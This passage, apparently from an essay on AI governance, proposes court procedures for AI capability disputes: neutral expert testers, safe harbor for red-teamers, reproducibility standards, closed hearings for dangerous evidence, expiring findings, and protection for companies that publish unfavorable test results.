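Better procedures may matter more than the choice of standard, because a judge with good evidence will often reach the same result under any standard.

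The oldest proposal is to use neutral testers. In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz suggested an institution, later known as the "science court", where impartial scientists would hear both sides of a technical dispute and publish their findings, leaving the policy decision to others. Critics replied that facts and values are hard to separate, and the government never set one up. That objection is weaker for questions like whether a particular model can complete a particular attack. A judge can already get some of the same benefit by appointing an expert.

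Testers also need protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith safety researchers or close their accounts. The main objection is that people with bad intentions could pose as researchers. A court order naming the testers would avoid this, and could also cover unreleased models.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that one of the largest AI research conferences require the materials others need to check a safety claim. It lists five types of claim, the evidence each requires and what developers typically withhold. A judge could use such a list to decide what an expert must hand over to the other side. Some of that material would be dangerous to publish, such as the prompts that got a model to explain how to make a pathogen.

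Courts can use closed hearings when evidence of a capability is too dangerous to publish. In 2011 the British government proposed extending these hearings to civil cases involving national security, and Parliament agreed in 2013. The judge sees the secret material, and a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate represents the party who cannot see it. Many special advocates opposed the plan as unfair, because they generally cannot discuss the secret evidence with the person they represent. In an AI case the court could close much less of the hearing, keeping the recipe or the exploit secret while making public the success rate, the number of attempts and the method used to elicit the capability.

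The European Commission proposed in 2000 that authorities should review precautionary measures as the science develops. An expiry date on a finding about an AI model would serve the same purpose. But repeated hearings are expensive, and a developer might wait for an unfavorable finding to expire. To prevent that, a judge could keep the restriction in place during a new test, provided the developer cooperates and the test has a deadline.

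The hardest problem is how to treat a company that publishes unfavorable test results about its own model. Hospitals faced a similar problem with medical errors. *To Err Is Human*, a report by the US Institute of Medicine, recommended legal protection for information that hospitals collect about errors to prevent them, and Congress passed a version of this in 2005. The objection is that such protection can hide evidence from the people who were harmed. A narrower rule would be better for AI. A court could refuse to treat a published test result as an admission of fault, or to impose punitive damages because of it, but still let a victim use the result to prove what the model could do. A company that concealed a danger it had found would get no protection.
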